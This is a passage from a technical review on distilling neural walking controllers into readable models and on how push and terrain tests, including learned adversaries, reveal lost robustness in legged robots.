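A copy of a walking controller may survive more pushes than its expert just because it walks more slowly, so the two should be moving at the same measured speed when pushed. Giving both the same speed command is not enough, because they may follow it differently. Acero and Li's copies followed their commands more closely than the experts did, so slow walking probably did not give them an advantage, but nobody has checked this under pushes.

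If a readable copy uses only 10 of the expert's 48 inputs, it may handle a sensor fault better because the faulty sensor is not among those 10. Comparing it with a small network trained on the same 10 inputs and the same data would show how much of the benefit comes from the readable form.

Reward is less of a problem in pure distillation, because the copy imitates actions that the expert's reward has already shaped. The copy should therefore be about as cautious as the expert. The 2019 racing study is consistent with this. Trees made with VIPER, the distillation method of Bastani and colleagues, failed on their training tracks as often as the networks they copied, from 24% of runs on the easiest track to 92% on the hardest. But if researchers make several copies and keep the one with the highest reward, they may again be selecting for speed.

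### A linear controller on slopes

In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020) trained a linear policy for a simulated quadruped, Stoch 2. The policy is a matrix of 220 numbers that maps 11 inputs to 20 outputs. The inputs are the trunk's roll, pitch and yaw at three successive steps, and two estimates of the ground's slope. The outputs shift, turn and stretch the path that each foot follows.

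A sideways push tested the robot outside its training data. In training, pushes lasted 0.05 seconds with a force of 60 to 120 newtons. The test push was 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds, while the robot was on a 9-degree slope. Its impulse (force times duration) was 20 newton-seconds, more than three times the largest in training. The robot kept walking and adjusted its step length and steering within half a second. It also trotted on slopes of up to 11 degrees, but it had trained on the same slopes, so that result doesn't show how it copes outside its training data.

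Paigwar and colleagues also report that the policy coped with slopes tilted in directions absent from its training. Its linear form may help, because reversing the tilt reverses the correction, even without a training example. A tree trained only on ground sloping left would respond to a rightward slope as it does to the most similar case in its training data.

This is still limited support for linear copies of neural experts. The policy learned from reward instead of copying a network, and the study did not compare it with one. A separate, fixed rule moves the feet along half-ellipses, so the linear part only has to adjust an existing gait, whereas a copy that outputs joint targets has to produce the whole stride. The published push test shows only one push, in simulation, and gives no failure rate.

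### Simple behaviour from complicated networks

A controller can behave simply even if its form is complex. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) describes ordinary neural networks trained with an extra reward for predictable actions. A second network predicts each action from the previous action and the robot's state before and after it, and the reward is larger when the prediction is more accurate. The resulting walkers had noticeably more regular gaits.

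The researchers then changed the robots' masses and added noise, neither of which was part of training. The table shows the share of undisturbed reward that each kind of controller kept, averaged over six simulated tasks. The last column shows an older method that rewards actions for being predictable from past actions alone.

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | Predictable from state and last action | Predictable from past actions alone |
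|---|---|---|---|
| Half the mass | 69.7% | 75.5% | 66.0% |
| 1.5 times the mass | 73.2% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Strongest action noise | 89.1% | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| Strongest sensor noise | 77.7% | 78.8% | 73.1% |

The new method clearly helped with changed masses, but its advantage under noise was only about one percentage point. The older method did much worse than ordinary training under action noise, probably because a controller can make its actions predictable from past actions by relying less on the robot's state, which makes it worse at correcting errors. This would resemble the copycat problem. The comparison is rough, though, because the older method had barely learned two of the six tasks.

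*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, rewarded regularity in both states and actions over the whole run. Across eight simulated tasks, its networks got higher rewards than ordinary ones under sensor noise, action noise and small changes in mass. They also did better on most tasks with no disturbance, so part of their advantage did not depend on the disturbances.

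These results support simple behaviour, but a readable copy may not behave simply. The pole-balancing tree is easy to read but switches its force erratically, whereas these networks move regularly despite being hard to read. An expert with a regular gait might be easier to copy accurately, though nobody seems to have tested this. But it would also visit a narrower range of states, and its recordings would give a copy fewer examples of recovery to learn from.

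### Memory

A controller that uses only the latest measurements cannot estimate anything that must be inferred over time, such as an unmeasured speed or a load on the robot's back. De Vries and colleagues compared formulas that use only the latest measurements with formulas that also have two memory variables. A short equation for each memory variable updates it continuously from the measurements and the controller's previous output.

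In the task with a mass on a spring, the two kinds did almost equally well when they received both position and velocity. The researchers then hid the velocity. All 20 evolutionary runs without memory failed, and the best formula they produced was

force = 0.75 × target − 0.11

The best formula without memory ignores the mass's position. A force that depends only on position acts like a second spring, and since this system has no friction, the mass would keep swinging. To stop it, a controller has to push against the mass's velocity, which it can only estimate by comparing positions over time. The best formula with memory had a cost of 63, compared with 903 for the one without memory and 73 for a neural controller with memory. The formulas without memory also failed on a two-link pendulum with hidden velocities.

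Memory also helped when the system itself changed. When the spring and friction were different in each trial, the best formula had a cost of 46 with memory and 110 without. But evolution was less reliable with memory, and some runs ended with a formula worse than any of the simpler ones.

The researchers tested one formula with memory, which controls the temperature of a chemical reactor, well outside the conditions in which it had evolved. It held the temperature near the target when the target changed partway through, when the incoming material grew steadily warmer, and when sensor noise was four times as strong. The temperature still wavered visibly under a simulated day-and-night cycle. The formula squares one of its memory variables, but that variable's equation draws it towards 2.92, so the square did not grow out of control. Raising a variable to a power is much less dangerous when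 something keeps that variable within range. The researchers did not run these tests on the formulas without memory or the neural controllers, so the results do not show which kind is most robust.

Walking controllers often receive information about the past even when their models have no internal memory. Paigwar and colleagues found it essential to include three successive orientations in the input, partly because they help to detect a slipping foot. The Go1 network receives its previous output, and Acero and Li's copies receive velocity estimates from a separate learned model. If an expert uses a longer history to detect a payload, a copy that receives only the latest measurements cannot reproduce the expert's response, however many trees or terms it has. Giving the copy the same history solves this problem, but it also gives the copy more past actions that it could simply repeat.

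## Can recovery from disturbances be taught during distillation?

If a copy falls after a push that its expert survives, its training data may have lacked such pushes, in which case adding some would help. But no amount of data would be enough if the copy's form is too simple or if the expert uses information that the copy doesn't receive.

The one-variable machine fails only because of missing data. A fine-grained tree trained on leans of up to 10 would recover from almost every push that the expert can handle. The additive copy that moved a hip by 0.017 radians instead of 0.20 is limited by its form, so more recordings of the same kind would not change its output. To distinguish the two problems, engineers can fit a neural network to the same inputs and data. If the network recovers and the tree doesn't, the tree's form is the likely cause.

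### Adding noise to the expert's actions

An easy way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert while it walks. In noise injection, the software adds a random error to each of the expert's actions before the robot carries it out. The recording pairs each state with the expert's original action, without the error, so it contains many small deviations and their corrections. The copy never has to control the robot during training.

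The noise has to be about the right size. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, set it from the copy's own mistakes:

1. Record some expert runs with noise and fit a copy to them.
2. On runs held back from the fit, measure the copy's errors, including which joints tend to err together.
3. Give the next noise the same pattern, scaled to the error expected of the final copy.
4. Record more runs, refit the copy to all the data and repeat.

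They compared five methods on four simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Tuned noise matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on the walker and the humanoid. Untuned noise, equally strong in every joint, produced unsafe controllers. On the humanoid, tuned noise took a third of DAgger's computing time. It lowered the expert's reward during recording by only 5%, whereas the controllers that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert.

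The copies in this experiment were networks of the same size as the expert, and each demonstration supplied only 50 state-action pairs. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for missing data, but not whether that remedy helps a copy that is too simple. The pole-balancing tree also learned from noisy runs, but it still could not settle because its force levels were too coarse.

Noise injection also has theoretical support. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can prevent runaway compounding errors without further queries to the expert, which fits the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues on spread-out data.

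However, noise matched to a good copy's errors is small. An R² of 0.98 means a typical error of about 14% of the normal variation in the joint targets, which is unlikely to disturb the robot as much as a hard push. Small noise can be enough, as in the one-variable machine, where noise in the force acts just like a jolt and the table assumes runs long enough to reach the largest possible lean.

| Largest noise per step | Largest lean in the data | Copy recovers from pushes below |
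|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 9.6 |

In the last row, the copy recovers from pushes far larger than any deviation in its training data. This works only because the expert's force stops growing at a lean of about 2.2, so a constant output is correct beyond that point. A walking expert might take a quick sideways step after a hard push, and data collected with small noise would never include that step.

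### Running DAgger with pushes and rough ground

DAgger can supply examples of large recoveries if the simulator pushes the robot, adds weight to it and varies the ground during the training runs. A push causes a large deviation whichever controller is running, so this would also fix a weakness of Acero and Li's procedure, in which large deviations were rare because the expert controlled the robot some of the time.

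Researchers already do much of this when the student is a neural network. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) trains a two-legged robot's student on the same kinds of terrain and commands as its teacher. Generating these runs is slow, so the researchers also reuse recorded states by changing the command and computing the teacher's response. The same method could provide Acero and Li's copies with examples of how the expert begins to walk backwards or turn, but the states later in those movements would still need to be simulated. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) covers nine skills and terrains, and labels each simulated robot's data using the expert for its terrain.

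Training runs can also start from states shortly before a fall. *SAC-Loco* stores the 150 time steps before each fall and uses them as starting states for training a separate recovery controller. That controller's teacher learned from reward, but the same starting states would also suit DAgger, because the right action matters most in them.

Even with this data, the copy may learn recoveries poorly. Recoveries make up a small share of the time steps, so an ordinary fit gives them little influence unless the researchers weight them more heavily. VIPER, for instance, weights each state by how serious a mistake there would be. If the expert itself cannot recover from a given state, the copy also learns nothing useful from the expert's labels for that state.

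### What coverage would cost

Collecting the data seems feasible, by a rough estimate. Combining 8 push directions, 5 push sizes, 10 phases of the stride and 4 speeds gives 1,600 cases for each terrain. At 2 seconds each, they take about 53 minutes of simulated time, compared with the 10 minutes that Acero and Li used for each gait.

DAgger would need to repeat these cases as the copy changes, and thirty rounds would take about 27 simulated hours. Running each case with every combination of three payloads and three friction levels would multiply that by nine, to about 240 hours, more than the 205 hours of simulated walking that trained each expert. But a simulator that runs 4,096 robots at once, as Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's did, could run all 1,600 basic cases in 2 simulated seconds. Random sampling could also replace the full grid, because neighbouring cases often need similar actions.

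The size of the copy may be a tighter limit. Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees 1,024 end points, too few to give each of the 1,600 cases its own action, and a recovery takes many actions. Some cases can share end points, but a small tree may still lose accuracy in normal walking if it learns recoveries. Boosted trees and EBMs have more capacity but are somewhat harder to read.

### Matching the expert's slope

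A copy can also learn how the expert's action would change if the state were slightly different. This is the slope of the action with respect to each input. Taylor-series imitation learning adds it to the error that training minimises:

error = difference in action + λ × difference in slope

The number λ sets how much the slope counts. In the two-system example based on the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues, the recordings did not show how the expert would correct p. The slope of that correction is −1.4 in one system and 0.9 in the other, so measuring it once would show which correction the expert uses. Software can calculate a neural expert's slopes directly, or estimate them by changing each input slightly and measuring how the outputs change. With 48 inputs and 12 outputs, each state has 576 slopes.

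*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the expert's robustness determines how much the copy has to match. Suppose action errors of size e push the expert off course by an amount proportional to e^ν. If ν is above 1, small errors have much smaller effects, and matching the actions is enough. If ν is between 1/2 and 1, the copy must also match the slopes, and if ν is between 1/3 and 1/2, it must match the curvature as well.

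Copying a more robust expert also takes fewer demonstrations. If we ignore slowly changing factors, halving the copy's deviation takes about 1.4 times as many demonstrations when ν is 2, but four times as many when ν is 1/2. In tests on an artificial system with ten variables, each version of the method began to perform poorly at around the predicted value of ν.

The researchers then tested slope matching on simulated robots, including a walker and a humanoid. Cloning with slopes nearly matched or beat standard DAgger and DART on every robot, without letting the copy take control during training or adding noise to the expert's actions. Adding slopes to DAgger and DART also improved them on the harder tasks. All the copies were neural networks, and the main analysis assumes that a copy can represent the expert almost exactly, so slope matching is again mainly a remedy for missing data.

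The method suits formulas and linear policies, but it doesn't work directly on trees, boosted trees or EBMs built from lookup tables, because their outputs change in steps and the slope is either zero or undefined. For trees, researchers could instead query the expert at many states near its usual path and add its actions to the training data. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a copy that matches a robust expert closely enough throughout the region around the expert's path will also stay close to that path, even if the copy isn't smooth. The added states must be physically possible, though, and changing one joint angle alone might put a foot below the ground.

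A slope describes only small changes around a familiar state. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) explains that slope matching deals with drift caused by the copy's own errors, not with changes in the environment. The paper therefore adds an adaptive controller, which compares the machine's predicted and measured motion and adjusts the action to cancel the difference. It demonstrates the combination on a simulated drone. A similar controller might help a quadruped carry an unexpected load, but the paper's equations assume that motion changes smoothly, and footfalls change it abruptly.

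### Handing control back to the expert

Engineers could keep the expert on the robot and switch to it in unfamiliar states instead of teaching the copy to recover. On the one-variable machine, the rule "use the expert when the lean exceeds 1" restores the full region of attraction. But the switch has to happen in time for the expert to recover, which means within 13 steps after the push to 5.

The quadruped controller in *SAC-Loco* switches to a recovery controller when a learned safety critic's estimate drops below a threshold. The critic is a network that estimates whether the recovery controller can still prevent a fall. It learns from trials that start the recovery controller in stored states from before falls and record whether it succeeds. This is more useful than only detecting unfamiliar states, because the robot may be safe in an unfamiliar state or already in danger in a familiar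 one.

Switching controllers helps only if the one that takes over can handle the disturbance. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a quadruped's neural student to ignore its camera when the images become unreliable. In the standard version, the teacher trains both with and without terrain information, and a learned gate keeps bad visual information from reaching the student's controller. The table shows how often the student crossed simulated slopes, stairs and rough ground with badly corrupted images, in 100 test episodes per terrain.

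| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher never practised without terrain information | 0% |
| Teacher practised without it, but the student had no gate | 73–96% |
| Teacher practised without it, and the student had a gate | 95–100% |

Most of the improvement came from training the teacher in a fallback behaviour, and the gate added a smaller gain. The gate opens and closes at different thresholds, which stops it from switching rapidly back and forth. A system that switches between a copy and its expert would need a similar precaution.

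Switching to the expert during recoveries would make the robot harder to certify, because the unreadable network would be in control when an inspector most needs to know what the robot will do. Switching to a second readable copy, trained only on recoveries, would avoid this problem if the copy worked well enough. Neither switch helps if the expert itself can't recover from the disturbance.

### Does a more robust expert give a better copy?

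The theory behind slope matching predicts that robust experts are easier to copy. Green and Sheppard (2024) tested a similar idea with readable models in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*. Their copies were trees that used a linear formula at each end point to predict the value the expert assigned to each action. For each of three small control tasks, they trained two experts to similar levels of reward and measured how much random noise in the action values each expert could tolerate.

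On CartPole, both experts earned the maximum reward of 500. Copies of the more robust expert earned between 54 and 75, depending on how the researchers pruned the trees. Copies of the less robust expert earned between 15 and 19, less than the 21 earned by random actions. On Mountain Car, copies of the more robust expert usually reached the goal, while copies of the less robust one usually did not. Results were mixed on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum.

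Fidelity did not predict these results. On Mountain Car, the copies that reached the goal had about three times as much error in their predicted values as those that did not. One expert's values may have been larger, which could explain part of that gap.

The study supports the idea that some experts are easier to copy, but it provides little evidence about pushes. When an expert's best action has a much higher value than the others, the expert tolerates noise in its values, and small copying errors rarely change the choice. Such an expert may still fall when pushed. The study used only two experts per task, and even the better CartPole copies controlled the pole badly. Green and Sheppard suspect that the poor copies reached states in which their expert had never learned to act well. They suggest training the expert further in the states its copy reaches, which would also improve the labels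 DAgger collects.

### When copying itself is the limit

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) shows that imitation can fall short even when the student keeps collecting expert labels. The experts had access to the full state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid, while the students were neural networks that received only a few recent camera images. The paper compares students trained with DAgger to students that learned directly from reward.

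Without motor noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and learned faster. The researchers then added random noise to every action in the humanoid and dog tasks, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Direct reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger as the noise grew, and outperformed it at the higher levels. Giving the DAgger students more images did not help.

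They think this happens because noise makes the robot's current state harder to infer from earlier images. The expert still reacts to details the student cannot see, so the student can only learn a compromise between the expert's different reactions. Reinforcement learning can instead find a strategy that suits what the student sees, such as a more cautious gait.

The study is only indirect evidence about readable copies, because it did not test trees or formulas, and Acero and Li's copies did not have to work from images. A small tree has a comparable limitation: it may send states that the expert treats differently to the same end point. But this limitation comes from the tree's form rather than its inputs, and reinforcement learning would have to work around it too.

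Training the expert with stronger motor noise can reduce the problem. For a robot with a noise level of 0.2, some experts trained at higher levels produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2. The gain was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Noise seems to make the expert respond more similarly in similar states, so confusing those states harms the student's performance less. Training the expert this way might also help a small tree, and it would be easy to test.

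Adding reward to the student's training does not always help. In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid's neural student handled harder versions of every terrain type when trained with DAgger alone than with DAgger and reinforcement learning combined. The researchers found that the reward pushed the student toward different behaviours on different terrains. *Parkour in the Wild* first uses DAgger to combine the skills, then fine-tunes the student with reward.

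### Training the readable controller directly

One argument for skipping distillation is that a controller trained directly can't lose anything in conversion. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) presents SYMPOL, the method König and colleagues later used for their verified trees. The tree uses ordinary yes-or-no tests when it acts, but the algorithm calculates updates as if each test's result changed gradually. This avoids the obstacle that led Acero and Li to train networks first.

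The researchers measured the loss from conversion as the gap in reward between the trained and final controllers, divided by its typical variation. Values above 0.8 count as large. The loss was about 2.5 for distilled trees up to eight tests deep, 3.4 for trees up to five deep, and almost zero for SYMPOL. The next table gives the average reward on the five control tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Neural network | Tree trained directly | Distilled tree, up to eight tests deep |
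|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Mountain Car | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Lunar Lander | 241 | −57 | −150 |

On the pendulum, training a tree directly worked much better than distillation, but on Lunar Lander both trees did far worse than the network. The small tree itself seems to be the problem there, however it is trained. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may not be ideal for tasks governed by physics. Training a tree is also less stable than training a network, because changing one test near the top can redirect every decision below it.

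One of their examples shows how a readable model can help engineers find what training data is missing. In a grid world, a tree learned to reach a goal by following the wall, and its rules showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. The tree got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the hazards. Retraining it with random positions fixed the fault. Adding pushes during training could similarly teach a walking robot to recover from disturbances, though a gait is much harder to read than a path through a grid.

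In *SMOSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025) also argue for direct training, because a copy's discrepancies from its original can grow over time as the two reach different states. They mainly criticize copies that explain a network while the network stays in control. For a copy that replaces its expert, the problem they describe is compounding error, which DAgger can reduce.

Their own controller consists of eight linear policies and a linear rule that picks one at each step. It scored 4,224 on the simulated Walker2d, close to the 4,358 of a network with about 40 times as many parameters. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree scored 1,815 on that robot, but the comparison is loose because the two controllers differ in training and type of model. The gap to the large network was wider on more demanding tasks. The controller scored 7,310 to the network's 11,810 on HalfCheetah, and 3,245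 to the network's 5,255 on Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors.

Neither study shows that direct training would work for a robot like the Go1, and their main experiments don't include pushes. A Go1 version of the eight-policy controller would need 588 numbers for each policy, plus the rule for choosing between them. Distillation has a better record with this kind of robot, since Acero and Li's boosted trees and EBMs have already controlled a walking 12-joint robot in simulation.

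Researchers could also combine the two approaches by distilling a tree with DAgger while pushing the robot, then training the tree further on reward with a method like SYMPOL, so that falls directly reduce its reward. There seem to be no published results for a readable walking controller trained this way.

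## Which tests would show that robustness was lost?

No one has published push tests of Acero and Li's copies, but researchers often push robots that run other controllers. Their methods, and the mistakes they have found in those methods, show what a fair comparison of an expert controller and its copy would need.

### What a push test has to specify

Pushes vary in force, duration, direction, point of contact and timing within the stride. In *P-BFM* (2026), for example, a simulated humanoid receives a force of 50, 100, 150 or 200 newtons on the pelvis for 0.2 seconds. The trial's random seed determines the direction, so competing controllers get the same push. The humanoid then has 3 or 5 seconds to return to within 30 degrees of its intended heading and 0.5 m/s of its intended velocity.

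Force alone is a poor measure, because a brief push moves the robot less than a long one. Researchers therefore use the impulse (force times duration), and divide it by the robot's mass to compare robots of different sizes. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, simulated a 137 kg humanoid, Valkyrie, that recovered from 2,000 newtons lasting 0.12 seconds:

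impulse = 2,000 × 0.12 = 240 newton-seconds

impulse per kilogram = 240 / 137 ≈ 1.75 newton-seconds per kilogram

The paper gives a value of 1.73, in a unit equivalent to metres per second, so this is the change in speed that the push would cause if nothing resisted it.

The next table applies this conversion to the largest pushes in four simulated tests. The HRP-2 figures come from an older study that Yang and colleagues use for comparison. The Unitree G1 appears in both *RecoverFormer* (2026) and *Hold Before You Step* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), a study of standing balance.

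| Test | Force | Duration | Robot's mass | Impulse per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRP-2 | 1,500 N | 0.025 s | 58 kg | 0.65 |
| G1, *RecoverFormer* | 300 N | 0.1 s | 35 kg | 0.86 |
| G1, Kim and colleagues | 80 N | 0.2 s | 35 kg | 0.46 |
| Valkyrie | 2,000 N | 0.12 s | 137 kg | 1.75 |

The HRP-2 push has five times the force of the one in *RecoverFormer* but a smaller impulse per kilogram.

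Where the push lands also matters. Valkyrie's controller was trained with pushes only to the pelvis, where it could withstand up to 240 newton-seconds in the forward-backward direction. The limit was 120 newton-seconds on the upper torso and 108 on the thigh or shin, where a push also tends to rotate the body.

The definition of a fall can also change the results. Kim and colleagues at first ended every run in which the robot tilted by more than 0.35 radians (20 degrees), but this also ended some runs in which the robot was lifting its arms and still standing. They changed the definition and rescored all 4,372 runs. Forty became recoveries, 22 became failures, and the results of two planned comparisons changed. A copy that leans further than its expert before recovering would look worse under a strict tilt limit, so researchers should settle on a definition before they see the results.

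### Pushes beyond the training limit

A controller's performance within its training range may not predict its performance outside it. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) trained six controllers for a simulated quadruped with pushes of 50 to 150 newtons, then tested them with 0.1-second pushes of 50 to 300 newtons while the robot walked at 0.3 m/s. The controllers differed mainly in how they set joint stiffness, the P in the PD rule.

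The table shows how often three of them stayed up. The last column is an estimate that assumes the test forces were spread evenly.

| How the controller sets stiffness | Pushes below 150 N | All pushes, to 300 N | Pushes of 150–300 N only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per type of joint | 100% | 81.6% | about 69% |
| One value for every joint | 98.7% | 90.4% | about 85% |
| Fixed, low | 99.1% | 83.1% | about 72% |

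Of the six controllers, the one with one value for each type of joint did best on pushes below 150 newtons, the range used in training, but worst over the full range. The one with a separate value for every joint did the reverse. Testing only within the training range would therefore have led an engineer to choose the wrong controller for harder pushes.

None of these controllers was a copy, but the same reversal could occur between an expert and its copy. Since the two learn from different data, a test should report results separately for pushes in the copy's training data, pushes that only the expert trained on, and pushes new to both. *ADAPT* (2026) similarly reports separate results for a humanoid under a 40-newton force inside the training range and a 60-newton force outside it.

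The pushes must also be hard enough to make the expert fall sometimes. In *RecoverFormer*, the robot recovered from every push of up to 100 newtons, but from as few as 68% of pushes between 250 and 300 newtons. A test at 100 newtons could therefore miss a large difference between two controllers at 250 newtons.

### Direction and gait

A robot's weakest direction depends on how it is walking. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, pushed a simulated Atlas humanoid for 0.2 seconds from many directions while it stood, walked forward or stepped sideways. It withstood up to 1,400 newtons in some directions. When walking forward, it withstood stronger pushes from the front or back than from the side. Sidestepping widened its stance, which made it more stable sideways and less stable forwards and backwards. Spoljaric and colleagues' quadruped also coped worst with pushes from the side.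 A copy could therefore match its expert against pushes from behind but fall after many sideways pushes that the expert survives.

An average over disturbance directions can hide a loss of robustness in some of them. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, tested two quadruped controllers on the same grid of disturbances. The controller with a learned component survived 77% on average, and the model-based one 50%. But removing parts of the learned component showed that letting it adjust the stepping rate had different effects in different directions.

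A test also needs enough pushes in each direction. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports over 300 pushes to Bolt, a two-legged robot, and gives the largest impulse it withstood in each 45-degree sector. One corner seemed unusually robust, which the researchers attributed to too little data there. Three hundred pushes across eight sectors average fewer than 40 per sector, and those must cover different push sizes and moments in the stride.

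*HuMBLE* also tests how a controller distilled from a teacher that followed recorded human motion responds to different commands. The controller fell when told to walk sideways while turning, the combination with the least training data, and under several fast commands. After further training with reward, it did not fall under any command in the test. This shows that a distilled controller can walk well on familiar commands and fall on others, but this one was a neural network, so the result is not evidence about readable models.

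### Hitting a real robot the same way twice

Researchers usually test real robots manually, with kicks, sticks or ropes, and these disturbances are hard to repeat. Kim and colleagues measured their pushes on a real G1 with a force sensor, but the pushes varied too much to show how a short delay in the controller affected the robot's balance.

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, propose testing legged robots with a linear impactor, a machine used in car-safety and helmet testing. Compressed air drives a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line into the robot, and the air pressure sets the ram's speed to within 0.1 m/s. They hit the humanoid robot Digit with the ram 36 times, under three controllers, while it walked on the spot.

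The ram tests measure each hit by the ram's momentum (mass times speed) just before contact. Force would be an unfair measure because it depends partly on how the robot reacts. A robot that gives way stays in contact longer, so the same ram exerts less force on it. The best controller withstood 26.4 kg·m/s, about the momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

A harder hit did not always have a worse result. One controller recovered from a hit at 3.214 m/s but fell at 3.216 m/s. Another fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. This may be because the robot's posture and step phase differed from hit to hit, although the researchers did not look for the cause. A single figure for the largest push survived is therefore unreliable, and comparing the expert with its copy requires several hits at each strength.

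Hardware tests are too slow to deliver thousands of hits. Weng and colleagues also stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row, to protect the robot. A practical plan would be to run most of the comparison in simulation and use the ram to check a few of the cases where the expert and the copy differ.

### Slopes, steps, and soft or slippery ground

Terrain tests can use the same design, giving every controller the same ground. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated copies of the quadruped ANYmal-D at a time over terrain of graded difficulty, with the same terrain and commands for each training method. A run failed if the trunk touched anything. On the hardest mix of terrain, their best method failed in 6.7% of runs, and in 10.1% when they doubled the sensor noise.

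Results varied considerably among the six controllers trained with each method. For one method, success rates on the harder terrain had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, larger than most of the differences between methods. A difference between one expert and one copy could therefore be due to an unlucky training run, so researchers should copy several experts.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also counted shin collisions on a real robot. If such near misses happen more often than falls, researchers need fewer trials to measure them. But a copy could stumble more than its expert without falling more, so counting near misses cannot replace counting falls.

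Soft and slippery ground is harder to simulate, and outdoor tests are often demonstrations. Spoljaric and colleagues trained a controller on a flat floor and showed it walking on grass, mud and sand, but they give no failure rate. Researchers could at least test slippery ground in simulation by lowering the friction below the range used in training.

### A thousand trials without a fall

The best evidence that ordinary push tests can miss a serious weakness comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They tested neural experts on the quadruped ANYmal and did not study copies. Their simplest controller walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s in simulation. They tried four standard tests, all with forces of up to 100 newtons on each horizontal axis:

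- a random push that stays constant
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push of maximum strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. Shi and colleagues then trained a second neural network as an adversary, which observed the robot and chose a new push at every time step. It learned by trial and error to make the robot fall. Under the same force limit, it succeeded every time.

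If a robot withstands 1,000 independent random pushes without falling, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per push, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of seeing no falls in 1,000 trials is (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 5%. A robot that met one such push an hour would then fall about every two weeks on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a fall, and 0.01% would take about 30,000.

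The limit also applies only to pushes drawn the same way as those in the test. Suppose the robot falls only after a particular sequence of ten pushes, each in one of eight directions. Random pushes would produce that sequence about once in a billion attempts, but an adversary that observes the robot can learn it.

### Small errors in combination

Shi and colleagues also attacked a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. Their adversary could change the speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s and the turning command by up to 0.5 rad/s. It could also add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation. All these changes had to be gradual.

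The robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. In the real test, the researchers intervened before it hit the floor. When they limited the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright. An error of 3 degrees is realistic, because they measured errors nearly that large while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

Within these limits, the adversary could not topple the robot using only commands, only orientation errors or only small forces on the feet, but it could with any two of them together. A test that varies one disturbance at a time would have missed this weakness. On stairs, the adversary learned to turn the robot towards an edge before making it fall.

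People were much worse at finding such attacks. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple controller with joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the commands. Only three succeeded within the five minutes each was given. Those three took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average to topple the robot, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary limited to roughly the same information and speed. Surviving a few kicks from an engineer is therefore weak evidence that a controller is robust.

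Shi and colleagues also tested domain randomisation by training another controller with random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without them, but it still fell to an adversary limited to 100 newtons. Random pushes rarely form the sequences that an adversary finds, so an expert trained with them may itself have weaknesses, which a copy may inherit.

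Retraining the DARPA controller with the adversary active in 5% of runs helped more. New adversaries could not topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. In disturbance tests on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the real robot quickly lost its balance under the original controller but stayed up under the retrained one.

Readable controllers may be just as vulnerable. Shi and colleagues' method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 under model predictive control, which plans each movement from explicit equations. Although that controller was not a distilled copy, its failure shows that readable equations alone do not protect a robot from such attacks.

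### More recent adversaries

Later work has mostly used adversaries for training. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues penalize their adversary for each time step it attacks, so it learns to attack only at vulnerable moments. It can change both the sensor readings and the actions of a G1 humanoid. They train the adversary and the controller in turns, and report that the real robot became more robust. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), adversarial training raised a two-legged robot's average time before falling under constant forces from 8.5 to 9.7 seconds.

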